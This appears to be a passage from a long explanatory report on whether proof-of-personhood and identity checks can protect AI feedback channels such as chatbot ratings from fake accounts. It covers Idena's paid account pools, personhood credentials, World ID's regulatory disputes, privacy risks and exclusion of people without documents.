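Bots didn't manage to pass Idena's puzzles during the study period, which ended in May 2022, but that is weak evidence about current models. Idena began adding noise to the images in August 2022 to make them harder for AI to recognise. If a program can solve the puzzles, the shared start time no longer limits an operator, who can run a thousand copies of the program at once.

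Meeting in person removes this weakness. At a "pseudonym party", people gather at an agreed time and each leaves with one token, without giving a name. The Encointer project has participants meet in small groups at randomly chosen places, all at the same time. These meetings are inconvenient, especially for people with jobs or children, and each group has to trust that the others didn't hand out extra tokens.

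| Method | Is she human? | Has she only one account? | Does it name her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Weak evidence | No | Not directly |
| Identity document | Yes, if the check is more than a photo | Yes, if each person can have only one such document and the service records its use | Yes |
| Iris scan | Yes, unless someone fools the device | Yes, apart from matching errors | No |
| Vouching | Yes | Weak evidence | No, though her vouchers know her |
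| Simultaneous online test | Only while AI fails the test | Nearly, with a maximum of two or three | No |
| Simultaneous meeting | Yes | Yes, if no group hands out extra tokens | No |

### How a personhood credential works

If every service ran its own iris scans or document checks, people would have to enrol repeatedly, and each service would hold sensitive data about them. With a personhood credential, an issuer checks a person once, and she can then prove to many services that she passed.

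Adler and colleagues set two requirements for credentials. First, an issuer must give each person at most one credential and limit the damage if people lose or sell their credentials. Second, services must know the holder only by a pseudonym, which neither they nor the issuer can connect to the holder's use of other services, even if they all share their records. The issuer can be public or private and can use any reliable check. For example, a government could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

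To enrol, a participant uses her device to create two linked numbers, a secret key that never leaves the device and a public key that anyone may see. After checking that she hasn't enrolled before, the issuer adds her public key to a list. It can record that it has accepted her tax number without recording which key is hers, which lets it refuse to enrol her again.

When a service asks for proof, her device uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A small example shows how a person can prove that she knows a secret number. All the results are remainders after division by 23:

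- Her secret key is 7. Her public key is the remainder of 2<sup>7</sup>, which is 13.
- She picks a random number, here 4, and sends the remainder of 2<sup>4</sup>, which is 16.
- The service replies with a random challenge, here 3.
- She calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so she subtracts 22 and sends 3.

The service then checks that

$$2^{3} \equiv 16 \times 13^{3} \pmod{23}.$$

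Both sides leave a remainder of 8, so she passes. The random 4 keeps the 7 hidden in her answer. An impostor could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which would work once in 11 attempts here but practically never with the enormous numbers in real systems. (With numbers this small, anyone could also find the 7 by trial and error.)

If a participant revealed which public key was hers, she could be tracked by it. With a personhood credential, her device therefore proves that her secret matches some key on the issuer's list without revealing which one. A ring signature, one of several known techniques for this, shows that a member of a group signed a message but not which member.

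The service still needs to notice if the same person comes back. Her device therefore also calculates a nullifier, a number that serves as her pseudonym on that service. It combines her secret key *k* with the service's name using a one-way function *H*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

$$\text{pseudonym} = H(k,\ \text{service name}).$$

The zero-knowledge proof also has to cover the calculation of the pseudonym. Otherwise a participant could prove that she holds a credential and then make up a new pseudonym each time.

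### One person, two ratings and a consultation

Suppose a woman with one credential rates a chatbot's answer. She later opens a second account and rates the same answer again, then joins a consultation that another organisation runs. Her pseudonyms might look like this:

| Action | Service name | Pseudonym | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | Chatbot ratings | 7f3a | A new participant |
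| Rating from a second account | Chatbot ratings | 7f3a | The same participant again |
| Joining the consultation | Medication consultation | c91e | A new participant |

The chatbot's developer can discard the second rating or count the two as one person's. If it compares its records with the consultation's, it cannot tell from the pseudonyms that 7f3a and c91e are the same woman. The two organisations might still recognise her by her browser or internet address, because the credential only prevents them from linking her records through the credential itself.

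A developer can choose how many of a person's ratings are linked to the same pseudonym. If it uses one service name for all ratings, it can cap each person's total and compare each person's ratings with other people's, as the detection methods described earlier require. If it uses a different service name for each question, each person can still answer a question only once, but the developer can't tell whether answers to two questions came from the same person. This would protect privacy better but also hide an account that votes strangely across many questions.

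Lost phones create another difficulty, because an issuer that doesn't know which key belongs to whom can't tell which one to cancel. Issuing a new key without cancelling the old one would leave two valid credentials. Short expiry dates limit this problem, because the old key soon stops working. But a new key also produces new pseudonyms, so a person who pretends to lose her key every three months could appear on a rating site as four people a year. This would matter little in a two-week consultation.

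The issuer could also cheat by adding keys that belong to nobody. A service couldn't spot the extra participants, because the proofs hide which key each participant uses. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, which could compare the number of keys on the list with the number of people enrolled.

### When several issuers serve the same person

The one-credential limit applies to each issuer separately. If a service accepts credentials from a government, an iris-scanning company and a vouching network, a person who enrols with all three can open three accounts. Each credential has a different secret key, so her three pseudonyms appear unrelated to the service.

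Adler and colleagues deliberately accept that one person could hold a few credentials from different issuers, because a single issuer would have great power over who could take part online and would leave people who distrusted it with no alternative. They argue that this tradeoff is reasonable, since three accounts allow far less deception than a hundred.

Three credentials per person may still be too many for a close vote. In a vote where 600 people prefer option A and 400 prefer B, B would win by 602 to 600 if 101 of its supporters used all three credentials and everyone else used one. These supporters wouldn't need to buy any accounts. If a quarter of all participants voted three times, a third of the votes would be extras. At that share, the supermajority rule of Shahaf and colleagues can no longer guarantee that honest voters have a way to change the status quo.

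A service can reduce the overlap by accepting issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each give credentials only to their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same type of identity card could also check privately whether another issuer has already accepted a particular card. Neither solution helps much when one issuer relies on passports and another on iris scans, because they have no common record to compare. The service could accept only one of these issuers, but it would then lose everyone who can't or won't use that issuer.

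### Paid participants on Idena

Idena offers unusually good evidence about what happens after a system verifies its members. Ohlhaver and colleagues studied the network from its launch to May 2022. They had little reason to exaggerate its problems, because one of them, Mikhail Nikulin, founded Idena, and both he and his coauthor Paula Berman held its tokens.

Idena paid members for passing its tests and helping to run the network. Rewards ranged from $1.60 to $98 per round, with a median of $14. To discourage people from selling their accounts, Idena locked a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the locked money, but doing so ended the account's verified status. Buyers therefore had good reason not to trust sellers, who could keep a copy of the key and withdraw the money right after the sale.

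According to the researchers, this deterred account sales. Operators instead paid people to keep taking the tests but controlled the keys themselves. The first sign was many accounts sending their rewards to the same address at the same time. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people who would take the tests for money or recruit others. Some participants used modified software that hid their secret keys from them.

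The operators could profit because the rewards were far above local wages. The researchers put the median wage at about $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, two countries where they confirmed the practice. A round took about 15 minutes including preparation, so someone paid the median wage would have earned about 55 cents in Russia or 18 cents in Indonesia, out of a typical reward of $14. Nobody knows what most operators paid.

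Idena put watermarks on the test pages to warn participants, but they had little effect. In March 2021, it let members openly hand the running of their accounts to a pool, which made pools visible but also cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 grew from 22% to 61%, while the share run individually fell from 62% to 27%.

The researchers then examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. Every one showed signs that somebody other than the members had their secret keys, such as several accounts issuing the same instruction at once. Money passing between pools suggested that some had the same operator, which left 23 separate ones:

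| Group in May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 23 largest operators | About 40% | About 48% |
| Three largest operators | About 19% | About 24% |
| Accounts run individually | 27% | 18% |

The 23 operators made up less than 0.6% of the separate parties on the network.

The blockchain doesn't record private agreements, so members who knowingly let a trusted friend manage their accounts would have left the same traces as people who didn't know what they were giving away. The researchers infer that most were in the second group, partly because they found almost none of the advertising or complaints they would expect from an honest service. That inference is weaker than the evidence about the keys. But a feedback channel would be equally vulnerable in both cases, since one operator could cast everyone's votes.

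Idena's votes were less distorted than its rewards. Each pool had only one vote, however many accounts it held, so the large pools had 61% of the accounts but about 2.4% of the votes. This doesn't show that a voting system can easily contain such operators, because they accepted the loss of votes to save money by pooling their accounts. An operator who wanted to influence a vote could have kept her accounts separate and voted with each one.

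These results suggest that a personhood check adds little to the cost of a small attack. At five ratings per account, 200 poisoned ratings would require 40 accounts, and so 40 willing people. At 55 cents per person, that would cost $22, compared with about $10 for 40 US phone verifications. The operator would also have to find these people, which probably takes more effort than buying codes from a website.

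Large attacks become much harder when each account must belong to a different person. In the simulation, moving from second place to first on a leaderboard took 15,000 accounts if each requested only three comparisons. Idena had 15,778 accounts at its peak, so an attacker would need to recruit nearly that many people and have them all keep the attack secret.

### Renting, coercion and theft

Adler and colleagues expect a strict limit to make credentials expensive on the black market, because someone who sells her only one can't easily replace it. Renting one out gives up much less, because a person who never votes on AI leaderboards loses nothing by verifying an operator's account on one and can still use her credential everywhere else. The pseudonym makes renting safer for her, since other services can't see what she did.

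They also warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them to bots. A limit on accounts per credential makes these farms less efficient, because the operator needs a new person each time someone reaches the limit and can't have one person verify accounts all day.

A service can require participants to repeat verification. In Ide and Sharma's interviews with 23 people, suggestions included regular biometric checks and credentials that expire. Idena repeated its test every few weeks, but its paid participants kept coming back to take it. A face check at every vote would be stricter, because the real person would have to be present each time. For 45,000 comparisons, these checks would again require much of the human labour that AI agents had made unnecessary, but honest users would also have to complete them.

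None of these checks reveals whether the person is acting freely. The strongest sign of possible coercion on Idena was a video from an Egyptian pool operator that showed children taking the tests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the children were being paid or thought they were playing a game. If a relative or employer demanded access to somebody's phone, the service would still receive a valid proof.

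Thieves can also target the process for replacing a lost credential. World ID's secret keys are not derived from the iris, so a leaked iris scan alone doesn't give a thief access to an account. But Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that a thief who could fool an Orb with the scan might obtain a new World ID in the victim's name and cancel the old one. The victim can't change her irises the way she could change a stolen password.

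### Verified people who let an AI answer

A person may also hand her account to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues see honest delegation as a benefit of personhood credentials. An agent could prove that it acts for a real person, and a service could suspend that person's credential if the agent misbehaved.

Biometric Update reports that World's AgentKit, introduced in March 2026, lets agents act on behalf of verified people. In October 2026, World announced World ID for Agents. The Indian Express reports in *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* that this product is meant to let financial institutions identify agents through proofs from the people who use them.

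These proofs make sense for a bank checking whether a customer authorised a payment, but a developer collecting opinions has a different problem. If 500 verified people each let an agent rate a chatbot's answers, and all the agents run on the same model, the developer may mostly be measuring that model's preferences. This isn't a Sybil attack, because each person has only one account.

The developer could forbid participants from having an agent answer for them, but a credential wouldn't help enforce the rule, since a participant may bring in the agent after signing up. The developer would have to look for other signs, such as an account that is active at all hours. Alternatively, it could let participants declare that an agent is answering and analyse those ratings separately, though people paid for their own judgement would have a reason not to declare it.

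### Where these systems are in use

World ID is by far the largest of the proof-of-personhood systems described here. The company behind it counted about 13 million verified people in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and about 17.9 million in April 2026 (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). That is roughly one person in 450 worldwide. About 1.1 million of them were in North America, so a consultation of Americans that required a World ID could draw on only a small and probably unusual group. Several countries have also restricted World's enrolment on data protection grounds.

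World's counts of verified people are easy to confuse with its larger counts of users and IDs. Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity* gives nearly 40 million users of World's app in January 2026, but only a little over 17 million verified humans. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reports 26.1 million World IDs but only 12.35 million people who had visited an Orb, in figures that appear to date from April 2025. A feedback channel that accepted any World ID would therefore have let in many people whom nobody had checked, so it would need to require proof of an Orb scan.

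Like Idena, World offers verified people repeated payments in its own cryptocurrency. An Orb scan entitles a person to these payments where local rules allow them, according to Blockworks' *Worldchain Token Transparency Filing*. People may therefore enrol for the money, and operators may have a reason to recruit them, though the Idena study doesn't show that this has happened on World. World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, makes it possible to charge apps for verification, but by October 6 World hadn't announced that it had begun charging.

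Most of the new uses are commercial. In April 2026, Tinder was bringing a test of World ID from Japan to the United States, and World was preparing a tool to reserve concert tickets for verified people. In October, World launched a banking package that includes identity checks in Zoom calls. Biometric Update's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* notes that none of the named partners was a bank. None of the AI feedback channels described earlier requires a World ID or any other personhood credential.

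Governments already know who their citizens are, so they could issue such credentials without scanning anybody's eyes. In 2024, Adler and colleagues pointed to a "Person Credential" that British Columbia was already issuing, to the European Union's planned digital identity wallets and to digital driving licences in the United States. They also described early projects that turn existing identity documents into private credentials. World has since moved in this direction too, releasing free software in September 2026 for making zero-knowledge proofs on phones. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) describes the software as suitable for age checks and digital identity.

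A digital wallet can prevent repeat voting without revealing the voter only if it produces a separate pseudonym for each service and the state cannot trace those pseudonyms back to her. If the wallet proves only that she is over 18, she can give the same proof from ten accounts. If it also reveals her licence number, the service can spot the repetition, but every other service that sees the number can recognise her too. Estonia's national identity card has this privacy problem because it is designed to show which citizen is acting.

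## What privacy do people give up when feedback requires verified identity?

If a developer verifies participants by name, it can link each person to her chatbot conversations and to her views on contested questions. An outside identity check moves some of this information to another company, which may leak it. A personhood credential can hide her name from the developer, but her internet address, her wording or a long history of ratings may still reveal who she is.

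### What a rating or an answer reveals

Developers keep ratings together with conversations because a thumbs-down means little without the answer it refers to. Anthropic keeps them for up to five years. If a woman asks a chatbot whether she can keep taking an antidepressant during pregnancy and then rates the answer, the record shows that she is pregnant and takes an antidepressant, which she may not have told her employer.

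A consultation may ask participants directly whether a chatbot should help people find an abortion clinic, or how freely it should criticise a religion. Adler and colleagues point out that anonymity lets people under oppressive governments express opinions without fear of retribution. Other people may not want their relatives to know their opinions.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions and religious beliefs, and to biometric data used to identify a person. A consultation that scans participants' faces could therefore hold several kinds of specially protected data about each of them.

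### Who learns what

The woman with the question about antidepressants might rate the answer under any of four designs:

| Design | What the developer learns | What the checker or issuer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Named account | Her name, conversation and rating | There is no separate checker |
| Document checked by an outside company | Her conversation and rating, and her name if the checker passes it on | Her name, photo, date of birth and document number, and usually which service sent her |
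| Biometric check | Her conversation and rating, and that she enrolled | An image of her face or iris, or a code made from it |
| Personhood credential | Her conversation and rating, and a pseudonym for this service | Whatever she showed when enrolling, but not where she uses the credential |

When an outside company checks a person's identity documents, it can hold her name while the AI company holds her conversation, so neither needs to have both. But the two companies usually share a reference number for the check, which lets them link her name to her conversation if they want to or if a court orders them to.

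A biometric check can leave out a person's name, but it collects a physical trait they can't replace. The iris identifies people more reliably than other biometric features and stays the same for years, according to El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026). World's iris scanner, the Orb, also photographs the face, according to Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026). A face is much easier to match with a name than an iris is.

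The last row assumes that the credential works as intended and that the developer doesn't already know her name. If she pays for a subscription with a bank card, a pseudonym on her ratings hides very little.

### How a credential can still give its holder away

The issuer and the service learn nothing by combining their records if each pseudonym depends on a random secret key that stays on the holder's device. But if a careless issuer calculates pseudonyms from nine-digit tax numbers instead, they are easy to trace. There are only a billion such numbers, so a computer that tries a million per second can match every pseudonym to a tax number in about 17 minutes.

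Timing can also reveal who a user is. If a user's device has to contact the issuer each time she uses her credential, the issuer can record when it does. If the service receives a proof one second later, the issuer and the service may be able to tell whose it was by comparing their records, even though the proof itself doesn't reveal her identity. A device that can produce proofs without contacting the issuer avoids this risk.

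The service still sees her internet address, and her internet provider knows which customer was using it. She can hide the address with a tool such as a VPN, but a developer looking for fake accounts may treat that as suspicious.

Organisers also ask for personal details to check that a group is representative. Suppose a consultation has 1,000 participants and records each one's state (of 50), age band (of ten) and sex. That makes 1,000 possible combinations. Even if each combination were equally likely, about 37% of participants would be the only person with theirs. Anyone who knew that a particular woman took part, and knew her age and state, would have a good chance of finding her answers.

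People's own words may also identify them, and a credential does not prevent this. People mention their employer, their town or a rare illness in conversations with a chatbot, and their comments in a consultation may resemble posts they have published under their own names.

The privacy risks grow as ratings accumulate. If a person rates 200 answers over two years under one pseudonym, a single conversation that mentions her name identifies her in the other 199. The ratings themselves can also identify her. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied film ratings that Netflix had published without names. Eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Somebody who knows a few of a person's ratings could therefore find her record and read the rest. This matters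 most when a developer publishes its feedback data, as Arena has done with some of its votes and conversations.

A developer can limit the damage by changing the service name used for the pseudonyms every month. This would split her 200 ratings among 24 pseudonyms, about eight each, and still allow a monthly cap on each person. But it also makes strange voting harder to notice, as a separate name for each question does.

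### Leaks of identity documents

The chat service Discord had to check identity documents when users disputed a decision about their age. In October 2025, Discord disclosed in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* that an intruder seeking to extort money from it had broken into the systems of 5CA, its customer support contractor. The intruder may have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users. The stolen data could also include names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff.

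A service that needs identity documents only for a brief check can still end up with copies elsewhere, because people who appeal mistakes may send their documents to whoever reviews the appeals. If an AI developer's check wrongly rejected 1% of a million participants, 10,000 people would have a reason to send documents to its support staff.

Companies can reduce the risk by deleting documents quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord tried another verification company, Persona, for less than a month, and that Persona could keep users' information for up to seven days. People later found some of Persona's front-end files (the part of its software that users interact with) online. This exposure was much less serious than the one at 5CA, but it again involved a company that most users hadn't chosen.

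### Regulators' orders on iris data

World has faced regulators in many countries, and their decisions show what a biometric check for AI feedback would have to satisfy.

One dispute is over whether people can freely consent to biometric scans when they are paid for them. World had paid people for iris scans, and Colombia's data protection authority ordered it to close there in October 2025, when nearly two million people had registered, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*, reports that the authority rejected the companies' appeals in June 2026, which made the closure final. The authority held that consent to biometric processing isn't free if it depends on a payment that affects the person's will.

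Prosecutors in São Paulo make a similar complaint in a 2026 lawsuit described in Biometric Update's *São Paulo challenges World ID’s biometric data collection practices*. They allege that operators scanned more than 400,000 people, mostly in low-income areas, in exchange for 300 to 700 reais each (59 to 138 dollars). They seek at least 240 million reais in compensation, about 600 reais per person.

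AI developers also pay annotators and panel members. They might face the same objection if they made a biometric scan a condition of that pay, although the pay would be for the work and not the scan. Consent would be more convincing if they offered another way to verify for the same pay. Torpey reports that World now offers to place Orbs in its clients' offices. Employees there may find it awkward to refuse a scan, even when no extra payment is involved.

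World and the regulators also disagree about whether iris codes are personal data. According to the decision by the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025), which led the European investigation, World argued that the codes aren't linked to names, and that outsiders have neither the cameras nor the algorithm needed to reproduce them. Since May 2024, the company has also split each code into parts held by different organisations.

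To hide the digit 7, for example, the system splits it between two organisations, giving one a random digit, say 4, and the other a 3. Each digit alone could belong to any number, but together they add up to 7. With a technique called secure multi-party computation, the organisations can compare two split codes without putting either back together.

Splitting makes theft harder, because a thief has to break into more than one organisation. It offers less protection from the organisations themselves if they are closely connected. In 2024, World had agreements with its European subsidiary and with Tools for Humanity that set a penalty for merging the parts.

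Colombia's authority accepted that encrypting and splitting the data are legitimate safeguards, but not that they make it anonymous, because the system can still single out an individual. World would have trouble avoiding this objection, since a system that recognises a returning person has to be able to single her out, even without her name.

The Bavarian authority, BayLDA, found that World had stored iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It ordered World to erase the codes, whole or split into parts, that it had collected through its European business up to December 13, 2024, to obtain explicit consent in future, and to let people have their data erased. If World ignored all the orders, it would face penalty payments of up to 440,000 euros, in addition to any fine. According to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024), the company said it would appeal.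 The deadlines for compliance start only when the decision becomes final.

The right to erasure conflicts with the purpose of the check. If World deletes a woman's iris code, it can't recognise her when she comes back. It can cancel her old credential at the same time so that she never holds two, but in a two-week consultation she could still vote, have her data erased, enrol again and vote a second time. An issuer could prevent this by delaying new enrolments until the consultation closes, but that would also keep out people who had never enrolled. World told the Bavarian authority that basing the system on consent would defeat its purpose.

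Spain's data protection agency stopped World's iris scans in 2024, after about 400,000 people had taken part, and a court rejected World's challenge. According to El País, World reopened in Barcelona in February 2026 but withdrew four days later, after the agency warned that it had to justify the scans as necessary and proportionate. El HuffPost's *Worldcoin, el proyecto de Sam Altman que pagaba por escanear tu iris* (2026) describes its activity there as still paused. A chatbot developer would probably struggle to show that such scans are necessary and proportionate for a thumbs-up button, since a cap on ratings and a weaker identity check might be enough.

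Some orders require World to delete data it has collected. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court gave it seven days to do so (Kenyans.co.ke, *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*). The court found, among other things, that World had collected data without a valid registration (Digital Policy Alert, *High Court in Nairobi ordered Worldcoin to delete biometric data*). The Kenyan regulator did not confirm the deletion until January 2026 (Kagonye, 2026, *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*). In November 2025, Thailand ordered World to delete data from 1.2 million people.

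Outsiders can't easily verify that a company has destroyed every copy. Colombia therefore requires an independent organisation to certify the deletion and provide technical evidence, as ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia* explains.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments, usually with the resident registration number that every citizen has. Users could still post under a nickname, which hid their names from other readers but not from the website.

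The government wanted to reduce abuse, but the measured effect was small. According to the country's communications regulator, 13.9% of comments were malicious in 2007, and the share fell by 0.9 percentage points the following year. Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a larger overall drop in swearing, mostly among people who rarely commented, while the most active commenters hardly changed.

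The rule also left websites holding a lot of identity data. In July 2011, when South Korea had about 50 million people, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran a popular web portal and a social network.

On August 23, 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down as a violation of free speech. The judges saw no clear reduction in illegal posts. They noted that users had moved to foreign websites, and that the rule discouraged people from expressing lawful opinions and exposed their data to theft.

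The rule was never meant to stop people from using several accounts, so its failure to reduce abuse is weak evidence about whether identity checks would stop Sybil attacks. The rule is more informative about the side effects of such checks. If occasional commenters change their behaviour most, an identity check on a chatbot's ratings might mainly affect people who rate once or twice, who supplied much of the data on early Arena.

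### What people say when they can be identified

*The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions* (Ong and Weiss, 2000) compared anonymity with a promise of confidentiality. The researchers gave students a chance to cheat and secretly recorded who did. Among the cheaters, 74% admitted it on an anonymous questionnaire, but only 25% did when the researchers knew their names and promised confidentiality.

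A document check with a good privacy policy resembles the second condition, and a personhood credential is closer to the first. But participants would have to believe that the credential hides their identity. A person who doesn't understand zero-knowledge proofs has to trust the developer's claim that it does, so she may be as guarded as she would be under her own name.

Anonymity can make answers worse. In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (2012), Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues describe three studies with college students. Anonymous students sometimes admitted more embarrassing things, but their reports were consistently less accurate and they put less effort into answering. The researchers suggest that people take less care when nobody can hold them accountable.

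How identity checks affect AI feedback probably depends on the question. Someone comparing two answers about spreadsheets has little to hide and might take more care under her own name, but someone asked how a chatbot should discuss homosexuality may give the answer she thinks is safe. No published experiment seems to have collected the same AI ratings with and without an identity check, so the size of either effect is unknown.

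If people change their answers when they are identified, verification distorts the result in a way that counting accounts would not reveal. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a proposed rule for a chatbot, and 550 privately favour it. If 100 of those 550 vote against it out of embarrassment, the rule loses by 450 to 550. Had everyone voted as they privately preferred, an attacker would have needed 101 fake accounts to defeat the rule by one vote.

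### What users think of credentials

In the 2025 study mentioned earlier, Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people about personhood credentials. The interviews took place in October 2024 and lasted about an hour and a half each. Nearly all the participants lived in the United States or Europe. They watched a short video about the credentials, then discussed six possible uses with the researchers, including banking, healthcare and chatbots.

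For most of these uses, participants preferred a credential based on a government document. For chatbots, they preferred a phone number, followed by an iris scan. A phone number is more familiar, but unlike a service-specific pseudonym, it can link a person's activity across every service that asks for it.

Several participants worried less about the amount of data collected than about not knowing what would happen to it. One said she would rather stay with email because she knew what the company was keeping. Another thought iris and fingerprint scans were less revealing than a face scan, and would accept either for a ChatGPT account. She might have felt differently if she had known that the Orb also photographs the face.

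Overall, participants trusted governments most to issue credentials. But some accepted private companies as issuers for chatbots and social media, and one didn't want a government credential for social media because it would add more surveillance. One participant who earned money from online studies saw a benefit in credentials because she thought bots were taking places she could have had.

These preferences are only suggestive. About two thirds of participants had a graduate degree, and about two thirds had a technology background. Some were recruited through paid research platforms, whose members may be more used to identity checks than most people. The researchers also presented the chatbot example with an iris scan, which may have made that option seem more natural. Participants were imagining an account on a chatbot service, not a rating attached to a private conversation.

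### Compared with tracking

Supporters of credentials can reply that channels without identity checks are often not very anonymous. To find fake accounts there, a developer has to look at devices, internet addresses, timing and voting patterns, and it may need months of history.

*Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) describes a Discord system that estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, device and activity data, and broader patterns on the platform. Most adults may never have to show a document, but Discord has to analyse their behaviour to make that possible. It still asks for a face scan or a document when the estimate fails or suggests that the user is not an adult.

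An unlinkable credential could make much of this tracking unnecessary. A developer could enforce a monthly limit of five ratings per person by storing only a pseudonym and a count from 0 to 5 for each person, and could delete both at the end of the month. Without the credential, the developer has to work out which accounts belong to the same person, so it would collect as much data about each account as it can.

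Adler and colleagues also argue that without credentials, if AI-run accounts overwhelm online services, institutions may turn to systems that tie a person's legal identity to a complete record of what she does online. A credential protects privacy much better than such a system, but it requires more from users than a thumbs-up button that asks for nothing, offered by a developer that keeps no device data.

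The argument also holds only if the developer stops tracking people, which a credential can't enforce. Because people can rent out their credentials, a developer has a reason to keep watching their behaviour after they pass the check. It would then hold both the pseudonyms and the tracking data. A developer could commit in advance to using only the pseudonym and the rating, and let an outside auditor inspect its logs, but it would then miss some rented accounts.

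## Whom do identity requirements exclude, and does that distort the feedback?

Identity requirements exclude people who lack documents, a phone or a nearby place to enrol, and people who could verify their identity but refuse. If those people's views differ from everyone else's, leaving them out can reverse a result, just as false accounts can. An identity check therefore improves feedback only if it removes more distortion than it adds.

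### People who can't verify

Biometric Update's *2.8B still excluded from digital ID as new gender gaps emerge* reports a World Bank estimate that about 800 million people had no legal proof of identity in 2025. An estimated 450 million are children with no birth registration, which leaves roughly 350 million adults, the group that matters for most AI consultations. More than half of the 800 million live in Sub-Saharan Africa, so a worldwide consultation that required documents would exclude far more people there than in Europe. The World Bank relies mainly on surveys for adults and on birth registration rates for children.

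A phone check often excludes people without ID too, because many countries require ID to buy a SIM card. According to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*, about 41% of adults without ID say they can't buy a SIM card. Biometric Update's *Digital ID systems fail migrants due to policy gaps, Caribou finds* reports that refugees in Kenya, including some with documents, have lost access to mobile money because of problems with SIM registration. It also says that the European Union's digital identity wallet, a possible source of personhood credentials, excludes migrants from outside the Union by design.

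Getting an ID can also be hard. In 2021 data from the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, adults without ID in low-income countries most often cited the paperwork required (46%), the distance to a registration point (44%) and the cost (40%).

Even fewer people have government digital IDs. About 2.8 billion people have no access to one. In the surveyed countries that have a digital ID system, the World Bank found that only about 32% of adults owned a digital ID and 23% had used it. A consultation that accepted only these IDs would currently exclude about two thirds of adults even in those countries.

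Rich countries have smaller gaps, but some groups are affected more than others. Enns (2026) reports in *How Standard Approaches to ID Verification Bias Survey Data* that almost 10% of American adults have no current driver's licence. Young people, poorer people, Black and Hispanic Americans and people with disabilities are less likely to hold current government ID. Some people without a licence have a passport, so a check that accepts both excludes fewer people. In the United Kingdom, almost 4.5 million adults own no smartphone, including more than one in four people over 75, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital ID must not deepen exclusion*. A credential that works only on a smartphone excludes them regardless of which documents they hold.

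### People who could verify but refuse

A dissident who fears exposure may have a passport and a phone but refuse to link either to her opinions. An undocumented migrant may hold a valid foreign passport but not want to show it to a company that a court could order to hand over its records. Research in ten African countries, described in Down To Earth's *Biometric IDs are being rolled out in Africa*, found that some people struggled to enrol because of disability, illiteracy or the cost of phones and data, while others stayed away out of fear and mistrust.

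Surveys probably understate how many people would refuse an identity check. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), support for age checks often disappears when people have to supply their own data. An organiser who relies on a survey may therefore greatly overestimate how many people will sign up.

Willingness to share personal details also varies between groups. *The surprising power of a click requirement* reports an experiment in which men disclosed more than women, with average scores of 9.80 and 8.21, and older people disclosed less than younger ones. Participants from the United States averaged 9.93 and those from India 4.31. The experiment asked for personal information, not passports, so its results can't predict how many people would refuse an identity check, but they give an organiser little reason to expect refusals to be random.

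People sometimes refuse identity checks because of the consultation's subject. If a developer asks whether its chatbot should report conversations about illegal work to the authorities, the people with the most to lose from such reporting are also the least likely to upload a passport.

### Aadhaar and food rations in India

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, links a number to a person's fingerprints and irises. The state of Jharkhand required it for subsidised food, partly to reduce the amount of food that never reached the people entitled to it. Between 2016 and 2018, the state also cancelled ration cards that it attributed to "ghost" recipients. A sample survey reported by The Wire found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

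The survey was part of a study by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, who found that the Aadhaar requirement reduced leakage but also excluded more genuine recipients and made others spend more time and money. Neither they nor their critics deny that the requirement hurt recipients, but they disagree about how much it helped. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, call the study's summary misleading and maintain that the requirement brought "pain without gain". In a reply under the same title, the three economists defend their finding that leakage fell once the state also reconciled its grain supplies with the records from the shops' machines.

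The 88% figure comes from a ration scheme and can't be carried over to an AI consultation. A similar failure rate could exclude more people from feedback than from rations, because people have less reason to persist. A family that loses its food has a strong reason to travel, queue and complain until somebody restores it, while a person whose scan fails when she wants to rate a chatbot's answer will probably close the page.

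Biometric checks also exclude more people when the same people keep failing. Suppose one scan in 20 fails. If failures are random, only one person in 8,000 fails three attempts in a row, but if the same 5% of people fail every time, more attempts don't help them. Age is one cause of repeated failures. Larkin and DiResta (2026), in *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials*, recall that age had caused problems with biometric checks in the national systems they studied earlier.

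### How exclusion can reverse a result

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a proposed rule for a chatbot. Group A has 800 members, of whom 45% support the rule, and group B has 200 members, of whom 90% do. That makes 360 + 180 = 540 supporters, or 54%, so the rule should pass.

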